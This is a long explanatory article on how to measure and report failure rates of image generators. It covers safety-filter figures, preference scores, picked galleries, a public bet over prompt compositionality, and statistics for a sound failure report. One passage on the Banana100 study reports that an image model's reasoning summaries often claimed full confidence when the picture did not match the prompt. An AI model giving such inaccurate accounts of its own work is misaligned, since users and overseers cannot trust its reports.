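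In instant mode, 22.0% of the images broke the rules before filtering and 0.87% did after. The first rate measures the generator alone, and the second measures the product, which checks its own images. In thinking mode, only 6.7% broke the rules before filtering, because OpenAI had trained that mode to turn a harmful request into a harmless one. After filtering, the rate was 0.84%. The two modes therefore look very different before filtering and almost identical after it, so a report that gave only one stage would have been misleading.

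The two cards also give different rates for the same model. Images 2.0 let through 0.87% in instant mode in April, but 1.64% as the baseline in September. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had changed the prompts or the grading, since it says its evaluation methods have evolved. Because OpenAI ran the old model again on the new test, readers could compare the two models directly. If it had published only the new models' results, a reader comparing them with April's would have concluded that Images 2.5 was less safe than its predecessor.

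Neither OpenAI's launch post for Images 2.5 nor the system card gives the share of images with a wrong count, a misspelt word or a face that changed during an edit. OpenAI could easily measure these rates, since it would need only a fixed set of prompts, a definition of each error and the old model as a baseline. It can also grade the content of images automatically. To test for dangerous knowledge, it had the models write answers to biology and cybersecurity questions inside an image, then marked them with its existing answer keys.

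Regulators and critics ask for safety evidence, and a company that publishes a 1% rate of unsafe images looks responsible. Publishing that 8% of posters contain a spelling mistake would mostly help competitors. These motives are a guess, but they would explain why the same company can report safety carefully in one document and image quality vaguely in another released on the same day.

### Preference wins and what they miss

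When developers give numbers for quality, the numbers usually come from people choosing between two images. OpenAI announced that gpt-image-2, the developer version of Images 2.0, led the text-to-image ranking on Image Arena, a public voting site, by 242 points within hours of the model's launch. Under the usual Elo formula, that lead means people would prefer its image to the runner-up's about 80% of the time.

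Google publishes a short document called a model card with each model. The card for Gemini 3 Pro Image, from November 2025, gives Elo scores from human raters for separate skills, such as rendering text and editing, next to the scores of competing generators. These scores are more informative than a gallery, and the breakdown by skill shows where a model's lead comes from. But Elo scores are relative, so they don't measure how often a generator fails. If one generator misspells 30% of its signs and another misspells 60%, the first will score higher, and a sign-maker still couldn't work out from the scores how many signs to throw away.

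Human preference tests can miss serious failures, as they did with Stable Diffusion 3. In March 2024 its developer, Stability AI, reported that human raters found it as good as or better than DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and Ideogram v1 at following prompts and at lettering. On 12 June the company released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a version that people could download and run. Users soon posted pictures of people with twisted, fused or missing limbs, most notoriously from prompts for a woman lying on grass. In July Stability AI acknowledged that the release had fallen short of its community's expectations, and in October it released an improved series, Stable Diffusion 3.5.

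The votes could be accurate and still have missed this, because the raters judged the largest version of the model, with 8 billion parameters, while the downloadable version, Medium, has 2 billion. A gallery made in a mode that the reader can't use has a similar problem.

Second, an average over many prompts can hide a severe failure on a few. If 2% of the test prompts had asked for a person lying down and the model had lost all of those comparisons, its overall win rate would have fallen by at most two percentage points. Each vote also counts the same, so losing a comparison because of a body with three legs lowers the win rate no more than losing one because of slightly duller colours. Users typed in an everyday request, got a grotesque image and posted it. A few dozen images of people lying down would probably have shown the company the problem before the release.

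## What can a few good or bad images prove?

Users picked the pictures that embarrassed Stability AI, just as companies pick the pictures in their galleries. Someone who asked for a woman lying on grass and got a normal body had little reason to post it. Still, the bad pictures showed a real fault. A few picked images, whether successes or failures, can be good evidence for some claims but not others.

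### One success refutes "never"

If somebody says that a generator cannot draw something, one correct picture proves them wrong, even if it took 500 attempts and later attempts fail. A gallery is therefore the right evidence for testing this kind of claim.

The best-known short form of the argument is a heading in *GPT 3*, an essay Gwern Branwen began in 2020: "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". He was answering people who tried one prompt on GPT-3, a language model, got a bad result and declared that the model lacked an ability. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did worse than chance with the original prompts and scored above 70% with better ones. Its arithmetic improved when people wrote long numbers with commas. Gwern compares sampling to an IQ test, which a child can easily fail on purpose but can hardly ace by accident.

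An image generator can get a picture right by accident. Parti placed objects on the left or right more or less at random, so about half its pictures of a cat to the left of a dog would be correct even if the word "left" had no effect. One correct picture therefore doesn't show that Parti followed the word, although ten in a row would happen by luck only about once in 1,000 times. OpenAI's grid of 16 objects is much stronger evidence, because a generator that placed objects at random would almost never fill every cell correctly.

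An image generator can also get a picture right because it is familiar with that particular scene. In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, the psychologists Conwell and Ullman (2022) note that DALL-E 2 could easily draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. They think the first picture probably came from the many images of spoons in cups in the training data, not from understanding the word "in". If they are right, the picture proves that DALL-E 2 can draw a spoon in a cup but is little evidence of how it handles unfamiliar pairs of objects.

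### When choosing is part of the job

Picked examples also make practical sense because many users pick too. Illustrators and designers look through drafts and keep one, so the best draft matters more to them than the average one.

Gwern counts how many sampled poems he had to read to find one worth showing. With the smallest version of GPT-2 it took a few hundred, with the largest version 50 to 100, and with GPT-3 about five, perhaps even three. If a model succeeds with probability p, a user needs 1/p attempts on average for one success, so Gwern's count is the inverse of the success rate. The fall from 50 or more to five made a great difference to users, but a reader who saw only the chosen poems could not have worked it out.

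A best-of-N gallery gives designers a fair idea of what to expect if they also make about N images and can tell which are good. Most people will notice a hand with six fingers, but far fewer will notice a wrong label on a diagram of the heart. People who can't spot such errors are no safer picking from 16 diagrams than using the first one.

### Fourteen prompts written to be hard

Critics of image generators have their own galleries, made up of failures. One of the earliest and most careful is *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (2022), by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson. They wrote 14 prompts to probe what they guessed were weak points and made ten images for each at the default settings. One prompt asked for Abraham Lincoln touching his toes while George Washington does chin-ups, and none of the ten images showed a chin-up.

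Five of the 14 prompts produced at least one fully correct image, and none produced ten out of ten. The paper doesn't give the share of all images that were correct, but its comments on individual images make it possible to count them. The prompt for a couple in evening dress caught in the rain without umbrellas gave six correct images, and four other prompts gave one each, including two doubtful cases. That makes ten correct images out of 140, or 7%. A supporter could truthfully say that DALL-E 2 managed 36% of some very hard prompts, and a critic could say that it got 93% of the images wrong.

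Marcus and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts were much harder than the ones people were showing off at the time. They used an image search to check how easily pictures matching three of their ideas could be found, then dropped two and changed the third. They also praise the "stunning" visual quality and note that DALL-E 2 nearly always included all the objects when a prompt named only two or three. They say the right measure of success depends on the use. The best image out of ten or a hundred is a reasonable measure for a graphic artist choosing among candidates, but an AI system in a safety-critical role has to meet a much higher standard.

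The paper selected its prompts but not its images, and it reports the results of all ten attempts, which is more than most launch galleries do. But the 7% applies to prompts that sceptics designed to cause trouble, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary users got a bad picture.

Even ten failures in a row prove less than they seem to. At the usual 5% level, the highest success rate p that fits n straight failures is

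p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a generator fails all ten tries at a prompt, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it fails all of four tries, the limit is 53%. So the nine prompts with no correct image might each have worked one time in five. Results also vary a lot between small batches. When Marcus and colleagues reran the umbrella prompt as an oil painting, five of the ten images were correct, but on a third run, with almost the same wording, only two were.

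In the June 2025 blog post *Image generation*, Marcus asked Google's Imagen 4 for a horse riding an astronaut, and all four images were wrong. Four images alone can't rule out a success rate of 50%, but he had reported the same failure in the first Imagen three years earlier, and other generators had the same trouble. He also distinguishes whether a skilled user can get a certain picture out of a generator from whether users can count on it to follow any given prompt. The failures are good evidence on the second question, since a reliable system would seldom fail four times in a row, but they are little evidence on the first.

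Picked failures also go out of date quickly. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis (2025) retested 17 older prompts, such as a rabbit with four ears and a violin with no bridge. ChatGPT had three attempts at each, and Davis explained what was wrong after every miss. In November 2024 it failed on 11 of the prompts. In July 2025 it failed on only four of those 11, including a bicycle with no wheels and an aeroplane with eagle's wings. The old model might also have succeeded on some of the 11 in a second run, so the real improvement is probably a little smaller. Still, a critic who reused the 2024 failures in late 2025 would have been wrong about most of them.

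### Prompts drawn at random

Conwell and Ullman avoided picking prompts for their difficulty by generating them at random. They took 15 relations from research on language and child development, eight of them physical, such as "on" and "under", and seven that involve an agent, such as "pushing" and "helping". For each relation, they made five prompts by drawing two participants at random from a list of six objects and six agents, with a few restrictions so that, for example, only a person, robot or animal could do the pushing. One prompt was "a box on a knife". When OpenAI's filter rejected a prompt, they drew a replacement at random. They kept the first 18 images for each of the 75 prompts, 1,350 in all.

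The study recruited 180 people online and dropped 11 who failed attention checks. The remaining 169 each saw ten prompts, with 18 images per prompt, and selected every image that matched. On average, they selected 22.2% of the images, with a margin of error from 18.3% to 26.6%. The rate was higher for relations with an agent (28.4%) than for physical ones (16.9%).

In the same data, people accepted significantly more than 0% of the images for each of the 15 relations, so DALL-E 2 sometimes drew every one of them to somebody's satisfaction. The share was not significantly above 50% for any relation, but someone could easily have made a gallery with one good picture of each.

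Within one relation, "touching", the results depended heavily on the prompt. People accepted 87% of the pictures of a child touching a bowl, but 11% of those of a monkey touching an iguana. Without the random draw, someone who wanted to praise or condemn DALL-E 2 could have picked whichever prompt suited them and reported its rate accurately.

This design has its own weaknesses. Few users ask for a box on a knife, so 22% isn't a typical user's success rate either. The judgements also depend on interpretation. As Conwell and Ullman point out, a viewer who sees one robot touching another may decide that it could be helping. And they tested only DALL-E 2, although they extend their conclusion to image generators in general.

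Other researchers could reuse the prompts, a large advantage over a list of anecdotes. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran them on DALL-E 3, generating ten images per prompt, after rewording 25 prompts that the newer filter might block. Average agreement for "on", "near" and "in" rose from under 40% with DALL-E 2 to above 80%. They then swapped the participants in 30 prompts, so that a tiger chasing a rabbit became a rabbit chasing a tiger. Agreement fell significantly, most for "chasing". This fits the suspicion that part of the success comes from familiar scenes.

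### A bet on the best of ten

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander predicted that image generators would soon learn to combine the parts of a prompt correctly, an ability that researchers call compositionality. A commenter called Vitor disagreed, because he thought it would take a real internal model of the world. They bet $100 on five prompts:

- a stained glass picture of a library, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth
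- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

On 1 June 2025 they would run the five prompts on the best generator available, with ten images per prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one image was "correct in every particular". Gwern would settle any disagreement.

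One success in ten images was therefore enough for a prompt, which is a lenient rule. The table compares a generator's chance of winning the bet with its chance if it were allowed only one image per prompt. It assumes that all five prompts are equally hard for the generator.

| Share of images that are right | Chance of winning with ten images per prompt | With one image per prompt |
|---|---|---|
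| 2% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 7% | 53% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | over 99% | 50% |

A generator that was wrong 93% of the time would have had a slightly better than even chance of winning.

Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, reporting that Google's first Imagen had got three prompts right: the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen would not generate people, so he had replaced them with robots. Parti got two prompts right within the 10 images allowed and a third in its 11th, so one more attempt would have let it match Imagen. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion got none right.

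Readers objected that the pictures weren't correct in every detail. The head of Surge, a company whose staff grade AI outputs, had his team look at them, and they accepted only the cat. They found no clear bell on the llama's tail and thought the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and waited. Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the later results, including Surge's verdicts.

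| Date | Generator | Graded by | Prompts right, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen, same pictures | Surge | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT with GPT-4o | Alexander; Gwern agreed he had won | 5 |

GPT-4o got all five right on the first try, and Gwern accepted the last basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

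The date Alexander won the bet depends heavily on the rule. By his grading, he won under the original terms in September 2022, while Surge's stricter reading put the win after January 2024. If two prompts had been enough, Surge's verdict on DALL-E 3 would have ended the bet in January 2024. If the first image had to be right, the earliest win on record is June 2025, although GPT-4o's image generation could probably have won when it came out that March. In this bet, the strictness of the graders moved the date by more than two years. Allowing ten tries instead of one probably moved it by only a few months, if we accept Alexander's grading of Imagen 3.

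Marcus (2022) objected to the ten tries at the time, writing in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* that no school pupil gets ten attempts at every exam question. He also complained that five prompts were far too few and that Alexander had tried several generators and reported the best. He compared the result to flipping a penny five times, since a fair coin has a 1 in 32 chance of landing heads every time.

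The comparison works better against a claim of mastery than against a claim of ability. A generator that combined words at random would rarely put a top hat on the cat and leave the man bareheaded, so one such picture is some evidence of ability. But five prompts can't show that a generator handles the many others people might write. Alexander had claimed only "some evidence", and he agreed that Marcus had a point about how little five examples can establish.

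By 2025 Alexander was using stronger language, describing the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality", which its terms had never tested. In his reply the next day, *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus granted that Alexander had won the bet but rejected the wider claim. He argued that the five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and that developers can fix any known problem with extra examples. He then asked GPT-4o for five characters in a row on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads. It failed four times out of four.

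Marcus picked this failure and doesn't say how many prompts he tried before he found it. He does report that GPT-4o correctly drew a new prompt of his, a scientist in a nightclub who holds a blue frisbee with a red basketball balanced on it. That scene is much like the ones in the bet, so memorised prompts are unlikely to explain the whole win. The stage prompt asks for many more odd details at once, and each is another chance to fail. A generator that gets each detail right 90% of the time, independently, would get all five details right in 59% of images and all ten right in 35%. Alexander found the same limit when GPT-4o could not quite manage a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven holding a key.

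So both men can be right. GPT-4o could draw scenes that no generator could draw in 2022, but it still failed on more complicated ones. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. The evidence so far supports him. *LogicVal* (2026) found that even GPT-Image-2 and Gemini 3 Pro Image often fail when a requirement depends on a relation between objects.

### When the rate matters

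One good picture shows that a generator can draw a certain thing, if luck is an unlikely explanation, and one bad picture shows that it sometimes fails, which few people dispute. Claims that a generator does a task "reliably" or "usually", has "mastered" it, or is better at it than another generator are about how often it succeeds. Supporting them requires counting successes over prompts that nobody chose for their results.

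Whether the count matters to a user depends on what happens to the bad images. A designer throws them away, so a low success rate means more time spent. At 7%, it takes about 14 images on average to get a good one, which is annoying but tolerable if each takes a minute to make and check. Someone who asks for a single image and uses whatever comes back gets a bad one 93% of the time.

In bulk production, nobody looks at every image. A shop that makes 10,000 product pictures at a 2% failure rate will publish about 200 faulty ones. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are faulty, the shop would have to check about 300 randomly chosen pictures and find no faults.

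Unattended agents, programs that carry out a long task without a person watching, are the hardest case because their errors accumulate. If an agent illustrates a 30-page manual with one picture per page, using a generator that is right 98% of the time, the manual will have no faulty pictures only 55% of the time. The agent could check each picture and retry, but only if the check catches mistakes. *Banana100* (2026) examined the reasoning summaries that Google's Nano Banana Pro returns with each picture, which usually end by comparing the picture with the prompt. In rare cases the summary noted a mismatch and the model started a second round. More often the summary expressed full confidence, even when the picture didn't match the prompt at all.

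## What does a sound failure report contain?

A sound failure report gives the failure rate along with the prompts, the number of images, the definition of an error and who marked the results. Two honest testers can get very different rates from the same generator if they make these choices differently. Reporting the choices lets someone else repeat the test and expect roughly the same rate.

Suppose a print shop wants to know how often an image generator misspells the text on a poster. The table shows an invented report that would answer the question.

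| Part of the report | What the shop reports |
|---|---|
| Prompt population | All 2,400 poster orders from last year |
| Sampling | A script drew 52 orders at random |
| When the shop fixed the prompts | Before making any image; it put the list online that day |
| Images per prompt | 4, all kept |
| Seeds and settings | Seeds 0 to 3, with the model version, image size, number of steps and guidance strength |
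| Prompt rewriting | Switched off |
| Definition of failure | Any letter, digit or punctuation mark in the requested text that is wrong, missing or added |
| Judges | Two employees marked every image separately and agreed on 190 of 200; a third settled the rest |
| Refused or missing images | 8, because the provider refused two of the prompts |
| Result | 30 of 200 images failed, or 15%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 24% |
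| Release | All prompts, images and marks |

### Choosing the prompts

The 15% failure rate applies to orders like this shop's. The same generator would fail less often for a shop whose customers want three words in large type, and more often for one that prints long notices. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) tested five open image generators on texts of different lengths. On average, 52% of the images had the right text when it was three tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), 13.6% at 10 tokens, 0.8% at 20 and none at 50.

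Drawing prompts at random from real orders keeps the tester's preferences from influencing the sample. If long texts are rare but important, the shop can draw a fixed number of orders from each length group, then weight each group's failure rate by its share of all orders to get the overall rate.

The shop should also finalize the list of orders before anyone sees an image. Otherwise, an employee who sees four bad posters could decide that the order was unusual and replace it with another. After a few such replacements, the measured failure rate would be lower even though the generator was no better. Publishing the list first, with a date, lets outsiders check that this didn't happen.

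A developer's report should also state whether the model was trained on the test prompts or on close copies of them, because such a model may have learned those prompts instead of the general skill. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that trained generators on the 800 prompts of GenEval 2, a recent benchmark, and then tested them on the same 800. For a stricter test, Li, Chen and colleagues built 800 new training prompts with the same grammar and made sure that none was identical to a test prompt.

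### Making the images

Making one image per prompt lets the shop test more prompts for the same money, while making several shows whether failures come from the prompt or from luck. The shop made four posters for each of the 50 prompts that the provider accepted, and 36 prompts gave no misspellings. Six gave one misspelt poster, two gave two, four gave three and two gave four. So only two prompts failed every time, and the shop got at least one usable poster from each of the other 12 that produced misspellings.

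Using seeds 0 to 3 leaves little room for picking images, but the image also depends on the generator's settings, so the report needs those too. Li, Chen and colleagues list the image size, number of denoising steps and guidance strength for every generator they tested. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, for example, made images 512 pixels square in 28 steps with a guidance strength of 4.5. When a commercial system doesn't show these settings, the tester can still record the model name, the mode and the date of each request.

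The wording that reaches the model can matter just as much. *T2LSC-Bench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested for semantic leakage, where words written on an object change the rest of the picture, as when a first-aid box labelled "SNACK BOX" comes with food around it. Across six generators, adding instructions to keep the label's meaning out of the scene cut leakage from 16.6% of images to 8.4%. A product whose prompt rewriter added such instructions could have about half the leakage rate of the same model without a rewriter. Testers who can't switch rewriting off should say so, and save the rewritten prompts if the system returns them.

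### Marking the images

A definition of failure should be clear enough that two strangers would mark the same image the same way. Wang and colleagues count an image as leaking only if something outside the labelled area, other than text, fits the label's meaning and wouldn't naturally belong with the object. They don't count repeated lettering elsewhere in the picture, or a blurred or deformed object. The shop's definition is less precise than it seems, because it covers a missing full stop but not a line that the generator set in capitals when the customer typed small letters.

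Some images can't be marked, for instance because an object hides half the lettering. Wang and colleagues allowed an "uncertain" mark and left those images out of the calculation. This hardly affected the leakage rate, because only six of 7,160 images were uncertain. If 10% had been uncertain, the rate would have depended heavily on how the researchers handled them.

The shop's two employees agreed on 95% of the images. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the posters were fine, and two people marking at random would also agree on most of them if they rejected as few posters as these employees did. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

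κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Here a is the share of images the judges agree on, and e is the share they would agree on by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each employee marked 30 of the 200 posters as failures, e is 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745, and κ is 0.80.

Wang and colleagues used a judge model, a program that marks images in place of a person, and compared its marks with people's on 420 images. The judge model and the people agreed about leakage on 90% of the images, and kappa was 0.80. Agreement was lower than in the shop but kappa was the same, because the researchers drew half of the 420 from images that the judge model had marked as leaking, so chance agreement was only 50%. The judge model received no information about which generator had made each image, and the people didn't see the model's marks. This blinding takes little effort and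 removes an obvious source of bias.

A check like this also lets us correct the rate for the judge's mistakes. Of the 210 images that the judge model had marked as leaking, people confirmed 175. Of the 210 that it had passed, people found leakage in 7. Over the whole test, the judge model found leakage in about 12.5% of images. If its mistakes were equally common in the whole set, the corrected rate is

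0.125 × 175/210 + 0.875 × 7/210 ≈ 0.133

or 13.3%. The false alarms and the misses almost cancel out here, but there is no general reason why they should.

### Refused and missing images

The provider refused two of the shop's 52 prompts every time, so 8 of the 208 planned images were never made. The 15% failure rate excludes them. Counting all eight as correct would make the rate 30 out of 208, or 14.4%, and counting them all as failures would make it 38 out of 208, or 18.3%. When many images are missing, these two limits can be so far apart that the rate is of little use.

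Customers also get no poster when the provider refuses their order, so the shop may care more about the share of planned images it could use, which is 170 out of 208, or 82%. A report that gives separate counts for correct, wrong and refused images lets readers calculate whichever rate they need. The separate row for blocked images in OpenAI's safety table serves the same purpose.

Testers often change prompts to avoid refusals, as Conwell and Ullman, Alexander, and Fu and colleagues did. This is a reasonable way to finish a test, but it shifts the test towards subjects that the filter allows, which may be easier or harder to draw than the ones it blocks.

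Wang and colleagues planned 7,200 images and got 7,160. All 40 missing images were of one subject, a Disney storefront, which two providers' safety filters blocked. GPT-image-1.5 lost all 24 of its storefront images and Qwen-Image-2.0 lost 16. The researchers removed the storefront from all six generators' results and recalculated every figure, and none changed by as much as half a percentage point. This is better than only noting the gap, because it compares all the generators on the same prompts.

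Releasing every prompt, image and mark lets others check the marking or apply a different definition. A shop that doesn't care about full stops could look through the 30 failed posters and work out its own rate without generating new images. If the orders contain customers' details, the shop running the test can change the names first.

### How precise is 15%?

If the 200 images were independent, the uncertainty would depend only on the number of images and the share that failed. A good formula for this is the Wilson interval. For a rate p measured on n images, it runs between the two values of

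(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 30 failures in 200 images, the interval is 10.7% to 20.6%. The simpler formula that many people learn first, p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n), gives similar limits here but breaks down for rare failures. With no failures at all, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the test had proved that the generator never fails.

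The shop's images are not independent, though, because they come in groups of four that share a prompt. If a poster has a difficult name on it, all four attempts are likely to go wrong. The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results for one prompt are. If ρ is 0, images for the same prompt are no more alike than images for different prompts, and if it is 1 they always succeed or fail together. With k prompts and m images for each, we can estimate it as

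ρ = (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W)

where B = m·Σ(pᵢ − p)²/(k − 1) measures how much the failure rate pᵢ varies from prompt to prompt, and W = m·Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(k(m − 1)) measures how much results vary within a prompt. The shop's results give B ≈ 0.327 and W ≈ 0.063, so ρ is about 0.5. Put another way, when one poster for an order is misspelt, each of the others has about a 58% chance of being misspelt too, compared with 15% for a random poster.

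The effective sample size is the number of independent images that would give the same precision:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 200 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 80

Using the effective sample of 80 instead of 200 in the Wilson formula widens the interval to about 9% to 24%. Making more images per prompt would hardly help. With 16 images for each of the 50 prompts, the shop would have 800 images but an effective sample of only 94, and no number of images per prompt could raise it above k/ρ = 100. Making one image for each of 200 different orders would give an effective sample of 200 for the same money as the original test.

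A tester can avoid estimating ρ by using a bootstrap, which draws whole prompts at random, allowing repeats, recalculates the rate, does this thousands of times and reports the range of the results. Wang and colleagues drew whole subjects instead, because each of their 50 subjects appears in 24 prompts. Leakage was 16.9 percentage points higher when the text on an object conflicted with what the object was than when the two matched, with an interval from 13.4 to 20.7. Treating all 7,160 images as independent would have narrowed the interval to about 15.7 to 18.1.

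When a test finds no failures in n independent images and n is large, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. This rule of three follows from the previous section's formula for a run of straight failures, which also applies to a run of successes. If the shop had found no misspellings in 200 independent images, it could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1.5%. With 50 prompts and four images each, the shop can't estimate ρ if nothing failed, so the cautious choice is to count prompts instead of images, which raises the limit to about 6%.

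A generator's score can vary between runs even when the prompts stay the same. In a measurement from November 2026, Li, Chen and colleagues trained many versions of two generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.2-klein, and scored each version twice, with one image per prompt. The score is a judge model's estimate, from 0 to 100, of how fully the images meet their prompts. Both runs used seed 900, but rounding and batching changed the images. The difference between the two scores had a standard deviation of 1.81 points across 82 versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 3.35 points across 40 versions of FLUX.2-klein. If the runs are independent, the difference has twice the variance of a single score, so the noise (standard deviation) in one score is smaller by a factor of √2, or about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein. Averaging over m seeds divides the noise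 by √m, so four seeds reduce it to about 0.6 and 1.2 points.

These estimates are probably too low, because two runs with the same seed start from the same random noise and may produce similar images. Even so, the one-image scores of two equally good versions of FLUX.2-klein would differ by more than 6.5 points about one time in twenty. The paper's proposed training method raised this generator's main score by 1.9 points, which a single run with one image per prompt could not have detected. The team averaged over four images per prompt and several training runs. Extra seeds don't remove the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, since even a score averaged over 100 seeds is precise only for the prompts in the test.

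### Comparing two generators on the same prompts

Suppose the shop now tests two generators on the same 200 orders, making one image per order with each. Generator A misspells 30 posters (15%) and generator B misspells 18 (9%). If the two sets of orders were different, equally good generators would show a gap this large by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff for significance. But the shop also knows which orders each generator got wrong.

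| | B correct | B misspelt |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 166 | 4 |
| A misspelt | 16 | 14 |

The 166 orders that both got right and the 14 that both got wrong don't help to separate the generators. On the other 20, only one of the two failed, and if they were equally good, each would be the one that failed about half the time. Instead A failed on 16 and B on 4. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven only about 1.2% of the time, so the shop has good evidence that B is better. This is McNemar's test, the one OpenAI used in its safety table. For larger numbers, a common approximation is

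(b − c)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the numbers of prompts on which only A and only B failed. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and here it is 144/20 = 7.2.

Pairing helps when the generators fail on the same orders. If they had shared only two failed orders, with each generator's total unchanged, the split would have been 28 to 16 and the statistic 3.3, which is not significant. In practice, pairing usually helps because difficult prompts tend to be difficult for every generator.

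With several images per prompt, there is no reason to match A's image from seed 2 with B's, because the same seed has different effects in different models. The shop should work out each generator's failure rate for every prompt, subtract one from the other, and divide the average difference by its standard error, s/√k, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and k is the number of prompts. Li, Chen and colleagues also compare scores prompt by prompt. They split FLUX.2-klein's prompts into three groups of about 120 and found that their method gained 3.8, 2.6 and 2.3 points over the original model, with standard errors of 1.1, 1.1 and 1.4. The first two gains are more than twice their standard errors, but gains of this size would be too small to distinguish from noise when comparing two one-image scores.

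### FineGRAIN's 27 failure modes

FineGRAIN, which Hayes and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, follows much of this checklist. The researchers analysed users' complaints about image generators, sorted them into 11 broad kinds and split these into 27 failure modes. They wrote 25 to 30 prompts by hand for each mode, about 750 in all. Five open generators each made one image per prompt, and a person marked whether each image showed the failure. Each prompt tests only one mode. If a prompt tested several, an image for "six oval stones" could lose marks because there were five stones or because they were round, and the score wouldn't show which.

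The table gives the failure rates for 11 of the modes. Hayes and colleagues published success rates, so these figures are 100 minus theirs.

| Failure mode | FLUX.1 [dev] | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours on the wrong object | 7% | 3% | 7% | 3% | 60% |
| Human bodies in motion | 21% | 52% | 83% | 100% | 76% |
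| Short text | 36% | 52% | 76% | 80% | 100% |
| Limbs and torsos | 47% | 67% | 73% | 93% | 73% |
| Position of objects | 50% | 77% | 83% | 77% | 90% |
| Physics | 57% | 83% | 77% | 73% | 83% |
| Negation ("no trees") | 75% | 54% | 54% | 82% | 54% |
| Reversed roles (a unicorn riding a man) | 93% | 93% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Blending art styles | 95% | 90% | 97% | 86% | 97% |
| Counting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
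| Long text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All 27 modes | 49% | 60% | 69% | 76% | 79% |

The table covers models from 2023 and 2024, and the best generators of late 2026 do much better, but it shows what a list of failure modes adds to an average. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was well ahead of the older Stable Diffusion XL on colours and short text. However, its pictures of people lying on grass embarrassed Stability AI, and it failed on every prompt about bodies in motion and on 28 of 30 about limbs and torsos. Its replacement, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, failed on 83% of the motion prompts and 73% of the limb and torso prompts.

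The overall rates are fairly precise. FLUX's 49% has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so its 11-point lead over Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large is real for prompts like these. The rates for single modes are much less precise. FLUX failed on 14 of 30 images of limbs and torsos, which gives a confidence interval of 30% to 64%. It did worse than Stable Diffusion XL on negation by only six images out of 28, which could be chance. Comparing two equally good generators on all 27 modes would produce, on average, more than one difference that looks significant at the 5% level. By the rule of three, even a generator that failed on every image for a mode could have a true success rate of about 10%.

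The prompts are meant to be hard, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. A counting prompt, for instance, might specify exactly two red apples and three yellow bananas on a plate, the kind of request Parti got wrong. In a further test with one, two and three objects, FLUX drew the right number 65.5%, 10.3% and 3.4% of the time. Stable Diffusion XL drew one object correctly only 13.8% of the time, although it had scored 98% on single objects in GenEval. The two sets of prompts must be very different, so a reader needs to see them before comparing the scores.

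Some of the definitions are also loose. The paper describes the mode "Surreal" as producing bizarre elements that the prompt didn't ask for, but the sample prompt asks for a tarantula in glasses taking an exam. Each image has only one human label, so nobody can calculate how often two people would disagree about what is surreal.

Hayes and colleagues also used the human labels to test automatic judges. In their FineGRAIN judge, a vision-language model answers questions written for each failure mode, and a language model compares the answers with the prompt. On prompts that at least one generator got right and at least one got wrong, FineGRAIN's verdict matched the human label 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore, an earlier automatic score. VQAScore was right on 84% of images for colours but under 30% for short and long text. FineGRAIN came close to the human labels on counting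 and long text, but on "Surreal" its verdict differed from them more than half the time.

Raw agreement has the same weakness here as in the print shop. About two thirds of all the images failed, so a program that marked every image as a failure would have agreed with people on about two thirds of them, but its kappa would have been zero.

### HEIM and its upkeep

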